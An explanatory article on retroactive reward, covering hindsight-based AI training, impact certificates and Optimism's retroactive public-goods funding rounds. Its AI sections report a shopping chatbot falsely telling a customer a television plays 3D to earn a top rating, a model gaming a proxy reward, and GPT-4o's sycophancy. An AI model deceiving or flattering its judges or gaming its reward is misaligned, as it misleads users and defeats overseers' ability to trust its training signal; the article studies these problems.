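# Retroactive reward for outcomes observed after the fact

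## Why a reward might wait until the outcome is known

Retroactive reward is a payment, or a training signal for an AI model, given for a piece of work after seeing its results. Most rewards come sooner. A foundation funds a research project based on the proposal, and a company training a chatbot scores an answer as soon as the chatbot has written it. That does little harm when the value of the work can be judged immediately, as with a sum or a translation. But when the value depends on what happens a month or a year later, an early reward relies on a prediction. Economists, programmers and AI researchers have all devised schemes that wait for the outcome.

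*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) prints a conversation between a shopping chatbot and a simulated customer who wants the cheapest television that plays 3D films. The three options are priced at $1,807, $1,475 and $953. The chatbot's product data confirm 3D playback for the two more expensive sets but leave it unspecified for the cheapest. The chatbot tells the customer that all three can play 3D films, and the customer picks the $953 one. Suppose the customer rates this advice at checkout, on a scale from 1 (very dissatisfied) to 5 (very satisfied). They give it a 5 because the chatbot was quick and friendly and seems to have saved them more than $500. If they then find at home that the set can't play films in 3D, they give the same conversation a 1.

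The chatbot is the actor, meaning the person, organisation or AI model whose work earns the reward. The customer is the judge, a role that a funder, a voter, a formula or another model fills in other cases. The outcome is what followed from the advice, here a set that cannot do the one thing its owner wanted. The 5 is a foresight judgement, which rests on a prediction of the consequences, and the 1 is a hindsight judgement, which the judge makes after seeing the consequences, real or simulated. Liang and colleagues argue that the foresight judgement is weak because it depends on the judge's beliefs about the future, which the actor has just spent a conversation shaping.

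The television example is an easy case because it involves a false statement, but foresight judgements can also be wrong when nobody has lied. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out research ideas that reviewers had already scored on paper. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, had generated the other 24. The researchers put about 100 hours into each project, and reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from scored the results. The AI's ideas scored 6.0 out of 10 for effectiveness on paper and 4.1 after they were carried out. The human ideas went from 4.83 to 4.78 for effectiveness, though their overall score fell by 0.6.

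The model is long out of date, so the study doesn't show what AI can invent now, but its findings about reviewers' errors are still of interest. The first reviewers overrated the effectiveness of one group's ideas and were about right on the other's, so a funder couldn't correct the error by marking every proposal down by the same amount. In most cases, the scores before and after the work were only weakly correlated.

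### The same stages in a different order

In retroactive schemes, the actor acts first. After a wait, someone observes the outcome, the judge rates it, and the actor receives the reward. With an ordinary grant, the judging and payment come before the actor acts.

*Retroactive Public Goods Funding*, by Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software, describes how people can be rewarded retroactively. Teams build and release public goods, such as free software that anyone may use. Evaluators later assess the work, partly with metrics and partly by reading and discussion, and divide a pool of money in proportion to the impact they find. Gitcoin quotes the usual rationale: "It's easier to agree on what was useful than what will be useful." *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding*, a research agenda for the field, accepts that looking backwards reduces the uncertainty,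 but lists measuring impact among the remaining problems.

When a language model makes the forecasts, the reward can come about a day later. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have a model forecast events at eight each evening, such as whether the high in Dallas on a given date will fall between 84 and 85°F. The model searches the web and gives a probability, which the system stores. At half past eight the next evening, a process called a resolver looks up what happened and attaches the answer to the stored forecast as a delayed label, a training label that exists only once the event has resolved. The system then computes the reward and updates the model. If the source has not yet posted a usable result, the system leaves the question out of the scoring.

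The last stage affects a person and a model differently. By the time a funder pays a programmer, the software already exists, so the payment can't improve it. The money could only have influenced her work earlier, if she expected to receive it. Suppose she thinks she has a one in five chance of receiving $50,000 in two years. That prospect is worth about $10,000 to her at most, and less if she doubts that the pool will still exist. She also can't use it to pay rent in the meantime. A reward she didn't expect at all would not have motivated her, although it might encourage the next programmer.

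A model can be trained without any such expectation. Training uses the reward to change the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs, so that outputs like the rewarded one become more likely. This works even if the model has no information about the reward, so nobody has to make it a credible promise. But the judge's mistakes also affect what the model learns. If the customer's 5 is the reward, training makes false claims about televisions more likely.

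### How ratings shape a model

The usual way to train a language model on human opinion is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In the process that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes, developers first teach a model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between alternative outputs and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences as a number. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to score higher, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Developers use a reward model because people cannot rate every answer. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, a reward model trained on human comparisons for about 33,000 prompts scored the answers in the final step. RLHF is now one part of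 a longer process in which developers also train models on problems with checkable answers.

What this training adjusts is the policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. Lambert's simplest example is a thermostat, whose policy might be to turn the heater on whenever the room is below 70°F. For a chatbot the situation is the prompt and the action is the reply. The reward is the number that the policy earns for an action, and when consequences stretch over time the standard aim is to maximise a discounted sum:

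r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. Liang and colleagues define the benefit to a user in the same way. Made-up numbers for the television example show how the choice of γ can make bad advice look good. The pleasure of a bargain counts as +1 on the day, and each of the next twelve months with the wrong television counts as −0.2. The purchase comes to about −0.75 at γ = 0.95 per month, but +0.80 at γ = 0.5.

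RLHF usually sets γ to 1, the most far-sighted value, but it still counts only the rewards within an episode. Lambert explains that an episode is normally one prompt and one reply, and that the reply has no effect on which prompt comes next. The twelve months with the television fall outside the sum, so they can affect the reward only if the judge foresees them.

That makes the rating at the till a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that stands in for the value one cares about. A proxy can be useful without being perfect, but it must rank options correctly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines a misspecified reward as one that fails to preserve the ranking that the true objective would give. The chatbot could say that all three sets play 3D films and the cheapest costs $953, or that only two certainly do and the cheaper of those costs $1,475. The first reply is false,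 and it would be rated higher than the second at the till but lower a month later.

Goodhart's law describes what happens when someone optimises hard for such a proxy. It is popularly worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart's own version concerned statistical regularities, which tend to collapse once people use them for control. According to Lambert, optimising the proxy in RLHF typically improves the true objective for a while and then makes it worse. Sometimes the true objective never improves. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tracked a legal reasoning model as it trained on a proxy that scored surface features of its answers. Over about 15,000 calls to the reward function, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed around zero.

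In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT‑4o model that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several changes that may have combined to cause the problem, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Users usually give these ratings before they know how a response has worked out for them. OpenAI believes the new signal helped to weaken the main one, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, and OpenAI went with the users. An earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.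 The episode does not prove that later ratings would have caught the fault, since OpenAI had not collected any to compare.

### Approval now, consequences later

A chatbot's flattery becomes apparent within days, but longer plans are harder to judge. An AI system might propose a new maintenance schedule for a power grid, with effects on blackouts that will take several winters to appear. The engineer responsible must approve or reject it that week. If she approves only plans she can check herself, she gives up every plan whose advantages she can't understand. If she approves plans because they look good, she is making a foresight judgement, and a system that learns from her approvals will get better at making its plans look good.

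*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that as AI agents carry out longer chains of actions, humans cannot approve each one. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of such agents, observes that long unattended runs rule out reviewing every action before it happens. The Singapore document proposes that people make decisions at fixed points, with more care where an action is risky or hard to undo, and that developers relax approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. The second proposal in effect rewards past results with autonomy. It works only to the extent that those results are known, and good short-term results are weak evidence about effects that take years to appear.

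Proposals for what to reward, and when, fall into four camps:

- Pay people for results: a funder rewards finished work according to the value it turned out to have, and the prospect of that payment draws people into work whose value nobody could have proved beforehand.
- Train on real outcomes: Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, reward a language model's forecasts once the events have resolved, so that the labels come from the passage of time and nobody has to write them.
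- Train on simulated outcomes: Liang and colleagues show the judge a simulation of what would follow from an AI's advice before asking for a rating, so that no real customer has to live with the wrong television.
- Reward only the plan: *MONA* (2025) has an overseer score each step by how promising it looks at the time, and keeps whatever happens afterwards out of the reward for that step.

People have repeatedly come up with the idea of paying for results. Astral Codex Ten's *Lewis Carroll Invented Retroactive Public Goods Funding In 1894* lists at least five independent inventions besides Carroll's, including a New Zealand economist's 1988 social impact bonds and Paul Christiano's 2014 impact certificates, which are tradable claims to the credit for a piece of work.

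Four questions divide the camps, and the television example raises all of them. The first is how to assign credit. A chatbot's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If the customer would have bought the $953 set whatever the chatbot said, that impact was zero, even if the customer ended up disappointed. A funder assessing software with hundreds of contributors has the same problem on a larger scale. The problem hardly arises for a model that forecasts the weather in Dallas, because the model is scored only on its own probability.

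Scoring in hindsight can also reward luck. The product data left open whether the cheapest set could play 3D films. If it had turned out that it could, the chatbot's invented claim would also have earned a 5 in hindsight. An overseer who scored the reply by what the chatbot knew at the time would mark it down in either case.

Delay separates the camps in practice as much as in principle. Han and colleagues can train on real outcomes because they choose questions that resolve overnight, whereas questions about the power grid take longer. On the human side, *Retroactive Funding* (Owocki, 2026) reports that this way of funding work has spread across several blockchain communities, but still lists cash-flow timing among its unsolved problems. Simulation removes the wait but requires trusting a world model, which simulates what would follow from an action.

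The sharpest disagreement is over the actor's influence on the judge. Liang and colleagues argue that the actor can corrupt a foresight judgement by making the judge too optimistic, and that using outcomes instead fixes this. *MONA* argues that rewarding later outcomes is more dangerous, because the actor can learn a multi-step plan that earns a high reward in a way the overseer never understood. Its alternative still lets the actor make a single step look better than it is, but *MONA* accepts this problem as easier to deal with.

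## Impact certificates: selling the credit for finished work

In 2014 Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who later helped develop RLHF, proposed that people who do some good should be able to sell the credit for it. Someone who has run a useful study or written free software can declare, in a line at the end of a blog post, that they own an impact certificate for that work. They can keep the certificate, divide it or sell it, and a buyer who accepts the scheme treats owning it as equivalent to having done the work.

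Christiano considered a certificate valid only if the people who did the work issued it and it is the only one for that work. A buyer usually has to trust the issuer on both points, much as a donor trusts a charity. Each buyer decides what the certificate is worth. Someone who would spend $100 to bring about a good deed should be just as willing to pay $100 for the certificate after somebody else has done it.

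The seller gives up the right to count the deed as their own. Kuhn sold half the impact of a blog post and, in *Explaining impact purchases*, told its readers to consider the post "only 50% as much of a good deed" as before. Christiano still expected most of the prestige to stay with the person who did the deed.

Impact certificates are meant to give charitable work a price. A baker can tell from the price of bread whether to bake more, but a researcher whose findings are free to everyone has no such price to go by. If everyone who cares about cosmology bought and sold certificates for it, the price of a given amount of progress would settle near the cost of producing a little more. Anyone who could produce it for less would profit by doing so, and anyone who could produce it only for more would be better off buying certificates.

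Christiano saw a drawback in that some physicists who produce a little cosmology as a by-product of other work would collect the same price as everyone else. Paying them has no counterfactual impact, because they would have done the work anyway. He guessed that many cheap opportunities go unused for lack of a reward, and that using them mattered more than avoiding these windfalls.

### The impact purchase of 2015

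In *$10k of experimental EA funding* (2015), Christiano and Katja Grace, a fellow researcher, tried out the idea by offering to spend $10,000 over the year on finished projects with long-term humanitarian benefits. (EA is effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most cost-effective ways of doing good.) Each seller named the smallest sum for which they would be willing to undo the project's effects, though nobody had to undo anything. The organisers estimated each project's impact and compared it with the asking price, in an auction meant to ensure that sellers did best by naming their true price. They planned ten rounds of $1,000 each.

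The first round received eight submissions, according to The Impact Purchase's *Impact purchase first round results* (2015). The organisers paid $600 for half of Kuhn's post reviewing whether donation matching works, and $400 for 3% of the work of organising parties to mark the end of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long piece of fan fiction. They did not value three submissions. Two of these were mentoring, whose value seemed too hard to assess, and arranging translations, which they could not separate from the translating.

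Their valuation of Kuhn's post shows how much guesswork was involved. They estimated that effective altruists and related groups raised about $500,000 a year through matching drives, and that a full understanding of matching would improve this by about $6,000 a year. They credited the post with a thirtieth of that understanding and counted three years of benefits:

$6,000 × 3 ÷ 30 = $600 in extra donations

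So they paid $600 for half of a project whose total effect they also estimated at $600. The Impact Purchase explained that the estimates were only for comparing projects, so an error that affected all of them equally would not matter.

*Impact Purchase: Round 2* records that they valued the founding of an effective altruism group in Melbourne at $70,000 and bought one seventieth of it for $1,000. In the third round they paid $1,700 for another seventieth, which implied a price of $119,000 for the whole. An outside buyer in the same round paid $200 for 0.4%, which implied $50,000. The two informed buyers' prices for the same work thus differed by more than a factor of two, so neither was much of a guide for anyone thinking of starting a similar group.

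By the time of *Final round of the impact purchase* (2015), the organisers had spent half of the $10,000. They abandoned the auction because trying to reward honesty had made the process much more burdensome for both sides. They had also realised that the incentives would never be very good with several buyers and repeated rounds. For the remaining $5,000, sellers were to send a one-sentence description and a price, then haggle with the organisers.

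The organisers found from the start that careful evaluation wasn't worth it for such small sums. They hoped it would become easier as comparable sales accumulated. The first buyers of impact had to work out each project's value from scratch, without the familiar prices that let a shopper judge a bottle of ketchup quickly.

Hoffman, in *Minimum viable impact purchases* (2016), raised the more basic objection that a seller who receives exactly enough to compensate for undoing the work gains nothing from the sale. The auction could pay more than the asking price, which partly answers him, but Hoffman preferred to change what was for sale. When a donor funds a project in advance, people usually split the credit between the donor and whoever does the work, and he suggested selling only the donor's share.

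This also suggests a price. Say a funder would have given $30,000 in advance for a year of research, and the research turned out twice as valuable as the funder would have expected. If the funder buys the certificate two years after it would have made the grant, and money grows at 8% a year, the fair price is $30,000 × 2 × 1.08², or $69,984. Hoffman also liked the arrangement for a practical reason. When someone else had funded a project, he had to check in whenever the work changed direction, and he thought he did better research when he didn't.

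### What the investor does

Kuhn and the other sellers had finished their work before anyone offered to buy it. A founder who needs money to begin cannot wait that long. As Hoffman notes, the economist Robin Hanson had already suggested in 2011 that people short of cash could sell their rights to a future prize. In an impact market, investors buy those rights.

Suppose a project costs $10,000 and has a 20% chance of producing an outcome that a retroactive funder will buy for $100,000. Before starting, the founder sells an investor part of the certificate for $10,000. If the project fails, the certificate is worthless and the investor loses the $10,000. If it succeeds, the funder pays $100,000, and the holders divide the money according to their shares.

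The expected payout is 20% of $100,000, or $20,000. An investor with half the certificate can expect $10,000 and so breaks even. To earn 10%, the investor needs 55% of the certificate, which has an expected payout of $11,000. The founder keeps the other 45%, worth $45,000 if the project succeeds and $9,000 on average.

The share an investor needs also depends on how likely they think the project is to succeed. An investor who puts the chance of success at 25% breaks even with 40% of the certificate and can outbid the first investor. One who puts it at 10% would need the whole certificate to break even, and would stay away. But investors break even only on average, and a single investment fails four times out of five. Even an investor who backs ten such projects has an 11% chance of losing on all of them.

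Whether the funder saves money depends on how well it would have chosen projects itself. If one in five of its own $10,000 grants would have succeeded, each success would have cost it $50,000, and the certificate costs twice as much. With one success in ten, the two methods cost the same. With one in twenty, the certificate costs half as much. At this price, the investor has to be more than twice as good as the funder at picking projects, unless the funder puts a high value on the time it saves by not reading proposals.

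Scott Alexander, who has run a grants programme through his blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a similar example in *Impact Markets* (2022), in which both sides can gain. Malaria projects cost $1 million each, a funder picks winners 25% of the time, and a shrewd investor does so 50% of the time. A success costs the funder $4 million on average and the investor $2 million, so any price between the two for a successful project leaves both better off. An investor has little advantage over the funder when the project is a charity that hands out bed nets and almost always succeeds.

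### What to sell, and who keeps the gain

Alexander's essay discusses the practical choices, starting with what the buyer gets. If the certificate carries full credit, a billionaire could claim to have built a village water pump that a teenager had laboured over. Some of the credit can't be transferred. Harvard may offer a chair to a biologist who cures malaria, but not to whoever bought the certificate. Alexander considers selling only the funder's credit, as Hoffman proposed, or always leaving a fixed share, perhaps half, with the team.

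In a simpler version, an investor buys a stake in a project's possible future prize winnings without claiming moral credit for the work. Manifund (2024), a philanthropic start-up that has run most of the trials, describes certificates this way. This avoids arguments about who did the good deed, but it also removes Christiano's reason for a funder to buy, which is that owning the certificate counts as having done the work. The funder's main reason to pay is then to encourage the next group of founders and investors.

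In either version the certificate has to be specific. A certificate for "curing malaria in Senegal" would invite disputes over who else contributed. One for handing out a stated number of bed nets in one region between two dates, with each partner's percentage of the credit written down, is easier to check. Hypercerts are a common format for recording such claims on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, and people can own fractions of them. Public records make it easier to notice when someone sells the same work twice, though they can't show whether the work did any good.

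Not every charitable token is an impact certificate. In 2021 the investor Paul Graham paid about $5.23 million in cryptocurrency for a token sold by Noora Health, but *Certificate of impact* points out that bidders in that auction were paying for the prospect of future impact rather than for past impact.

The opening price is also hard to set. Suppose everybody knows that a $1 million project will produce $5 million in benefits. If the founders sell the whole certificate for the $1 million they need, the first investors to notice can resell it for nearly $5 million without contributing any judgement. An auction would give that gain to the founders instead, but Alexander worries about this too, since donors may not want to pay for founders' personal luxuries. He calculates that charitable projects would cost twice as much if founders generally kept half of their certificates.

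He also mentions an AI safety researcher on an ordinary six-figure salary whose work big foundations might value at $10 million a year. If the foundations had to pay the full value, they would get the same research for many times the price. But a funder can offer just enough to draw people into the work, even if the result is worth more to it. *Summer 2022 EA Forum Contest*, a report by Impact Markets, a group that ran an early trial, argues that a funder that thinks a project is worth $10 million should be free to bid $1 million.

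Investors, however, need some idea of what the funder will eventually pay. A published tariff, such as $1,000 for every life saved, would give them one, but it works only for results that can be counted. It also invites the problem that Goodhart described. If a funder promised $500 for each person educated about rationality, a founder could give each one the shortest lesson that qualified. Letting the funder judge what to pay avoids this but leaves investors less certain. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has suggested that funders value the whole project and buy any share at that rate, so that they can't get a lower price by making sellers compete.

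Investors can also lose money because the pot of prize money is fixed. If a funder sets aside $1 million and investors put $10 million into projects, the investors will lose 90% of their money on average, however good the projects are.

Alexander's compromise on founders' pay is to have investors bid for smaller shares instead of offering more money. One offers the $1 million for 25% of the certificate, and another offers it for 21%. If the funder later values the project at $5 million, the investor who bid 21% receives $1.05 million. The founders keep the other 79% as credit but can't sell it, because the funders agree not to buy it. That leaves most of the gain with the funder and the people it wants to help. Alexander wrote of his designs, "I really hate all these options". He also warned that investors might back projects that could do great harm, because the certificate would at worst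 go unsold.

### The trials

Impact Markets held its contest in 2022 for posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. Of the 20 valid submissions, 17 existed before the contest. The organisers were fairly sure that the contest had caused people to write the other three.

The first full trial with investors began in March 2023. Alexander and Manifold Markets, a site for betting on future events with play money, promised at least $20,000 for successful forecasting projects. Investors put $33,220 into 18 projects. About six months later, five judges valued the results, and the organisers offered the median valuation for each. Alexander's *Impact market mini grants results* (2023) reports that only one project would have made its investors a profit at those prices. He and his co-organiser then raised their offers for two others they especially liked, which made three projects profitable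 and brought the total payout to about $31,000. Founders had kept some of the shares, so the investors as a group received only part of this payout.

The best return came from a course on rationality and effective altruism at the University of Maryland. Its founder had sold the entire certificate for $300. He expected about ten students and got 60, and the judges valued the project at $7,500, or 25 times the investment. All of that money was owed to the investor, though Alexander invited the founder to contact him about recovering some of his other expenses. The course received less than 1% of the money invested and accounted for nearly a quarter of the payout.

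The largest investment, about $8,000, went to a project that subsidised betting on Polymarket, a real-money prediction site. The project did what it had promised, but the judges had trouble seeing why anyone needed it. A relative of the founder had put in about $7,400 of the money, so the investment is weak evidence that the market misjudged the project. Investors passed over the Base Rate Times, a news-style page of forecasts that its founder had valued at $20,000. He built it with his own money, and the judges would have paid $6,000 for it. An ordinary grant for the cost of the work could have suited both sides.

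Six months was also too short for much hindsight. The value of the Maryland course depended on how many students would still be committed years later, and by one of Alexander's rough calculations it could have been worth $100,000. Another project, which used hypercerts to fund investigative journalism in India, was still unfinished. One judge valued it at $50,000 and the other four gave relatively low figures, so the median was $1,000. These valuations relied on the kind of prediction that certificates are supposed to make unnecessary. Alexander recognised this and offered the holders a choice between $1,000 immediately and a later valuation of anything from nothing to $10,000.

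He gave the trial 4 out of 10. It had shown that such a market could operate, but he and his co-organiser disagreed with many of the investors' choices, and the whole purpose was to please the final funders. Manifund, which grew out of Manifold, rated its 2023 certificate programme 7 out of 10 overall, describing it as "working as intended, but not yet hitting product/market fit".

Its next trials were less encouraging. Between November 2023 and February 2024, a fund for projects that would benefit Manifold's users paid $16,000 to 12 of them. The organisers made monthly offers so that founders would not have to wait, but nobody accepted one before the final round, because the offers covered only work already done and holders expected more later. An automated trading system kept prices too high, partly because nobody could bet against a project without already owning shares in it. Manifund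 reported that the best projects had received no money from investors in advance, and concluded that a simple prize would have worked just as well. An essay contest with the newsletter ChinaTalk attracted no investors.

The most ambitious market accompanied the 2024 round of ACX Grants, Alexander's grants programme. He gave $1.35 million directly to 33 projects and let the unsuccessful applicants offer certificates. Investors put about $50,000 into 12 of these remaining projects, at a combined valuation of around $200,000. The market started with a weaker pool of projects because the most obviously promising ones already had grants.

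The 2024 market also offered investors a weaker reward. A lawyer had told Alexander that certificates were unregistered securities, which in the United States he could sell only to people with high incomes. Anyone could invest in the 2024 market, but investors would receive their winnings as money to give to other charities. When interest was low, a donor gave 24 volunteers $500 each to invest and later gave one of them another $5,000. The volunteers directed about $17,000, and many left thoughtful comments on the proposals. But they were spending a donor's money, so their choices are weak evidence of whether people would risk their own.

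Five funders had agreed to consider the finished projects, and Manifund estimated that together they gave away between $5 million and $33 million a year. This addressed one of Alexander's complaints about the 2023 trial, which had a single buyer with a small budget. But the funders' aims varied so much that investors found it hard to predict what they would pay for. In its review of early 2024, Manifund said it was "less excited by impact certs than before" and had not yet found a case where they led to better funding decisions.

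The five funders were due to make their awards in 2025, but neither Manifund nor Alexander appears to have published any results, so the return on the $50,000 is unknown. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that Alexander's next round, held that year, gave grants to 42 of 654 applicants. In July 2026, Manifund still listed the 2024 round among its impact market rounds, but listed the 2025 round separately, alongside ordinary causes such as science and AI safety.

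## Retroactive public-goods funding: a pool that pays for past work

Investors in the 2024 ACX market had to guess what five funders with different aims would eventually buy. In July 2021, a team at Optimism, working with Vitalik Buterin, proposed a simpler arrangement in which one buyer commits its money before the work begins. The EA Forum credits the post, *Retroactive Public Goods Funding*, to Jinglan Wang and colleagues. People who make free software and other public goods can struggle to earn a living, even when thousands of companies rely on their work, because users don't have to pay for it.

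Optimism is a network that processes transactions for Ethereum more cheaply. It earns fees when people use it, so it has a reason to reward software that attracts users. It pays these rewards in its own tradable token, OP, and its *Retro Funding 2025* reports that 850 million OP is set aside for them.

The proposal calls the buyer a "results oracle". The oracle rewards projects that have proved valuable, since people agree more easily on a project's value in hindsight. As with impact certificates, the prospect of payment is meant to attract programmers and investors beforehand. In his notes on the proposal, Andy Matuschak compares this to a start-up whose early backers make their money when the company is sold.

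In the simplest version, experts draw up a list of projects and the oracle pays each one a fixed amount. In a more complex version, each project has a token that the oracle promises to buy at a minimum price. Suppose that price is $10, but a trader expects the oracle to raise it to $15 as more people come to depend on the software. She might offer the programmer $12 for the token today. Optimism's rounds have been closer to the simple version, with voters dividing a pool and projects receiving their share directly.

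Optimism calls its aim "impact = profit", meaning that contributors should gain as much from the network as the network gains from them. If a tool is worth 100,000 OP to the network and its makers have already earned 30,000 OP from it, a reward of 70,000 OP would close the gap. The slogan came from a first-round argument over what counts as a public good. It allows rewards for things that fail the textbook definition because one person's use leaves less for others, such as an event with limited places. But nobody has a reliable figure for what a tool is worth, and Optimism's *RetroPGF2* (2023) quotes a voter asking whether to take the equation literally.

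### Voting on projects

In the first round, in late 2021, 22 voters known as badge holders divided $1 million among 58 projects. They used quadratic voting, in which casting n votes for a project takes n² credits (Buterin, 2021, *Review of Optimism retro funding round 1*). A voter with 100 credits could cast ten votes for one project, or five votes for each of four. The tenth vote for a project takes 19 credits, while the first vote for another takes only one, so voters have a reason to spread their support and to cast many votes for a project only when they feel strongly about it.

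Quadratic voting should also discourage people from voting on projects they don't understand, since every vote uses up credits they could spend elsewhere. But Buterin noticed that leaving a project blank counted as a vote to give it nothing. His example was ethereum.cn, which publishes technical material in Chinese. Hardly any badge holders knew both the language and the community well enough to judge it.

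The top project received exactly three times as much as the one in 25th place, which Buterin thought too small a difference. He blamed the payment formula for not squaring the totals, a step Gitcoin uses in its own funding rounds. Squaring would have made the ratio nine to one.

Buterin thought the winners were somewhat better than those in a comparable Gitcoin round, where the public had also backed promising new projects. He recognised that this is weak evidence that hindsight improves the choice of winners, because the badge holders were also a smaller and more expert group than the public.

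The voters also debated whether to favour projects that still needed money. Buterin imagined a young developer with a 50% chance of a retroactive reward and a 30% chance of success by some other route. If voters ignore need, she has a 35% chance of ending up with nothing. If they reward only people who haven't succeeded elsewhere, her chance of getting nothing falls to 20%, which makes the work less risky. But an investor with small stakes in many projects would hardly notice the difference, and teams might hide their income to look poor. Buterin favoured giving need only a little weight.

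In the second round, in March 2023, 69 badge holders divided 10 million OP. All 195 nominated projects received something, according to Optimism's *Announcing the Results of RetroPGF 2* (2023). Payments followed the average of the votes, so each voter in effect controlled about 145,000 OP. A voter who gave a project a tenth of their ballot could bring it about 14,500 OP, even if nobody else supported it.

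Voters complained that they had far too many projects to review, and the median voter supported 30. The application form asked about past impact and sources of funding, but many teams described their hopes for the future and named their funders without giving amounts. Many recipients were surprised to be paid, which Optimism took as a sign that the prospect of a reward was not yet attracting much work or investment.

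The third round, in late 2023, was much larger, at 30 million OP. Optimism received 1,594 applications and excluded more than 900, many of them spam, which left 643 for 145 badge holders to consider. Each project's reward now depended on the median of its votes, and a project needed at least 17 votes to receive anything. A median is harder for a few colluding voters to shift than an average. Voters could also skip projects outside their expertise without lowering the result, as long as enough others voted.

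Optimism's *RetroPGF 3* (2024) reports that the median badge holder spent 16 hours on the round. Anyone who tried to review every project in that time would have had about 90 seconds for each. Applicants worried about reaching 17 votes and sent badge holders private messages asking for support. OSO's *Lessons learned from two years of Retroactive Public Goods Funding* concludes that such large rounds turn into popularity contests. (OSO is Open Source Observer, which analyses data for Optimism.)

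Badge holders could publish lists of suggested payments so that others could rely on their expertise. But the lists had no quality control, and most of the 20 most popular lists gave no clear reasons for their figures. The results also favoured small applicants. Protocol Guild, a group of more than 100 Ethereum developers, received the largest reward, 660,000 OP, or about 6,000 OP per person, while the 112 people who applied as individuals averaged about 15,000 OP.

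### Metrics, experts and random guests

Applicants in the third round had reported their own results in ways that voters couldn't compare. For the fourth round, in mid-2024, Optimism considered only apps running on its network and others built with the same software, where public records show how much people use them. The 108 voters chose among 16 metrics instead of rating projects. These metrics included the fees that users paid for transactions and the number of users who appeared to be real people. If a voter divided their ballot equally between those two, a project with 10% of the fees and 2% of the users would receive 6% on that ballot.

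The hypothesis behind the change, according to Optimism's *Retro Funding 4*, was that metrics would help voters express what they valued and judge individual projects more accurately. Voting took an average of two hours. In a survey afterwards, 71% of responding voters thought the method more accurate than reviewing projects, though they rated their satisfaction with the results at only 4.8 out of 7. There was no independent measure of accuracy to check these opinions against.

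Choosing a metric also meant choosing how unequal the payments would be. Cervone, in *Opening up the ballot box again (RF4 edition)*, identified groups of voters with similar preferences and simulated the results if everyone had voted like each group. About a quarter of voters concentrated on fees. If everyone had voted like them, a project in the top tenth would have received 16 times as much as the median project. Just over a fifth preferred logarithmic scales, on which going from 1,000 transactions to 10,000 adds the same amount as going from 100 to 1,000. Their choices would have reduced the ratio to 6 to 1, compared with the actual 9 to 1. Optimism found that some voters had not understood what a logarithmic scale would do.

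The metrics also missed things voters cared about, such as quality. Four in five ballots included a bonus for open-source software, but it was hard to check whether a project was open source. Auditors found 20 problems among the 94 projects that qualified, including files whose licences contradicted the project's own.

For the fifth round, in autumn 2024, Optimism went back to rating projects, this time for work on the underlying software. It invited 27 outside experts because it believed people with subject knowledge would better understand each project's impact. Each voter rated the 20 to 30 projects in a randomly assigned category. Of the 111 voters, 56 counted as experts based on their programming history.

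The experts voted differently from the non-experts. Cervone calculates in *Opening up the ballot box (RF5 edition)* that go-ethereum, a widely used program for running Ethereum, would have received 146,000 OP more if the experts alone had voted. Experts agreed on which projects were best but not on how much to give them. Non-experts agreed less about the best projects and spread their money more evenly. Voters later saw both sets of results, and Cervone recalls from his notes that about 80% of those who answered a survey preferred the experts' version.

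Across both groups, 80% of voters gave something to every project in their category. The resulting payments were the most even of the five rounds, which encouraged teams to split their work into several applications. Typical payments changed a great deal from round to round:

| Round | What voters rated | Projects paid | Median payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2021) | Projects | 58 | $14,670 |
| 2 (2023) | Projects | 195 | 22,825 OP |
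| 3 (2023) | Projects | 501 | 45,000 OP |
| 4 (2024) | Metrics | 230 | 13,000 OP |
| 5 (2024) | Projects, by category | 79 | 93,000 OP |

The pools and the kinds of work also differed, so the voting method explains only part of this. But a builder looking at the table in 2024 would have had little idea what to expect from the next round.

The sixth round rewarded work on Optimism's governance and tested a different kind of guest voter. Most badge holders had been chosen through personal trust or past contributions, and Optimism wanted to know whether people picked at random would vote differently. It first drew names from its social media followers, but Optimism's *Citizenship learnings 2024* reports that only 2% of them agreed to take part. It then asked for volunteers, and drew the guests from the more than 200 who came forward in two days. This weakened the comparison, because people who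 volunteer to judge governance work are unlikely to be typical followers.

Ballots came from 60 guests and 78 regular voters. The regular voters then decided how much the guests' votes should count, which Citizens' House's *Retro Funding Round 6* describes as a safeguard against guests capturing the process. They chose to count the guests' votes in full.

### Voting on a formula

By the end of 2024, Optimism thought that its payments still did not reflect differences in impact and that builders couldn't plan around annual rounds with new rules each time. For Season 7, which ran from February to July 2025, it moved to monthly payments calculated by a formula. One programme rewarded applications and another rewarded programming tools, each with up to 8 million OP. Badge holders would choose the formula for each.

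The ballot for applications, which Cervone posted as cerv1.eth in *Retro Funding S7*, offered three options. Superscale favoured projects with high current use, Acceleratooor favoured fast growth, and Goldilocks favoured steady use over time. Voters could approve more than one. Goldilocks won with 53 approvals, against 36 for Superscale and 16 for Acceleratooor.

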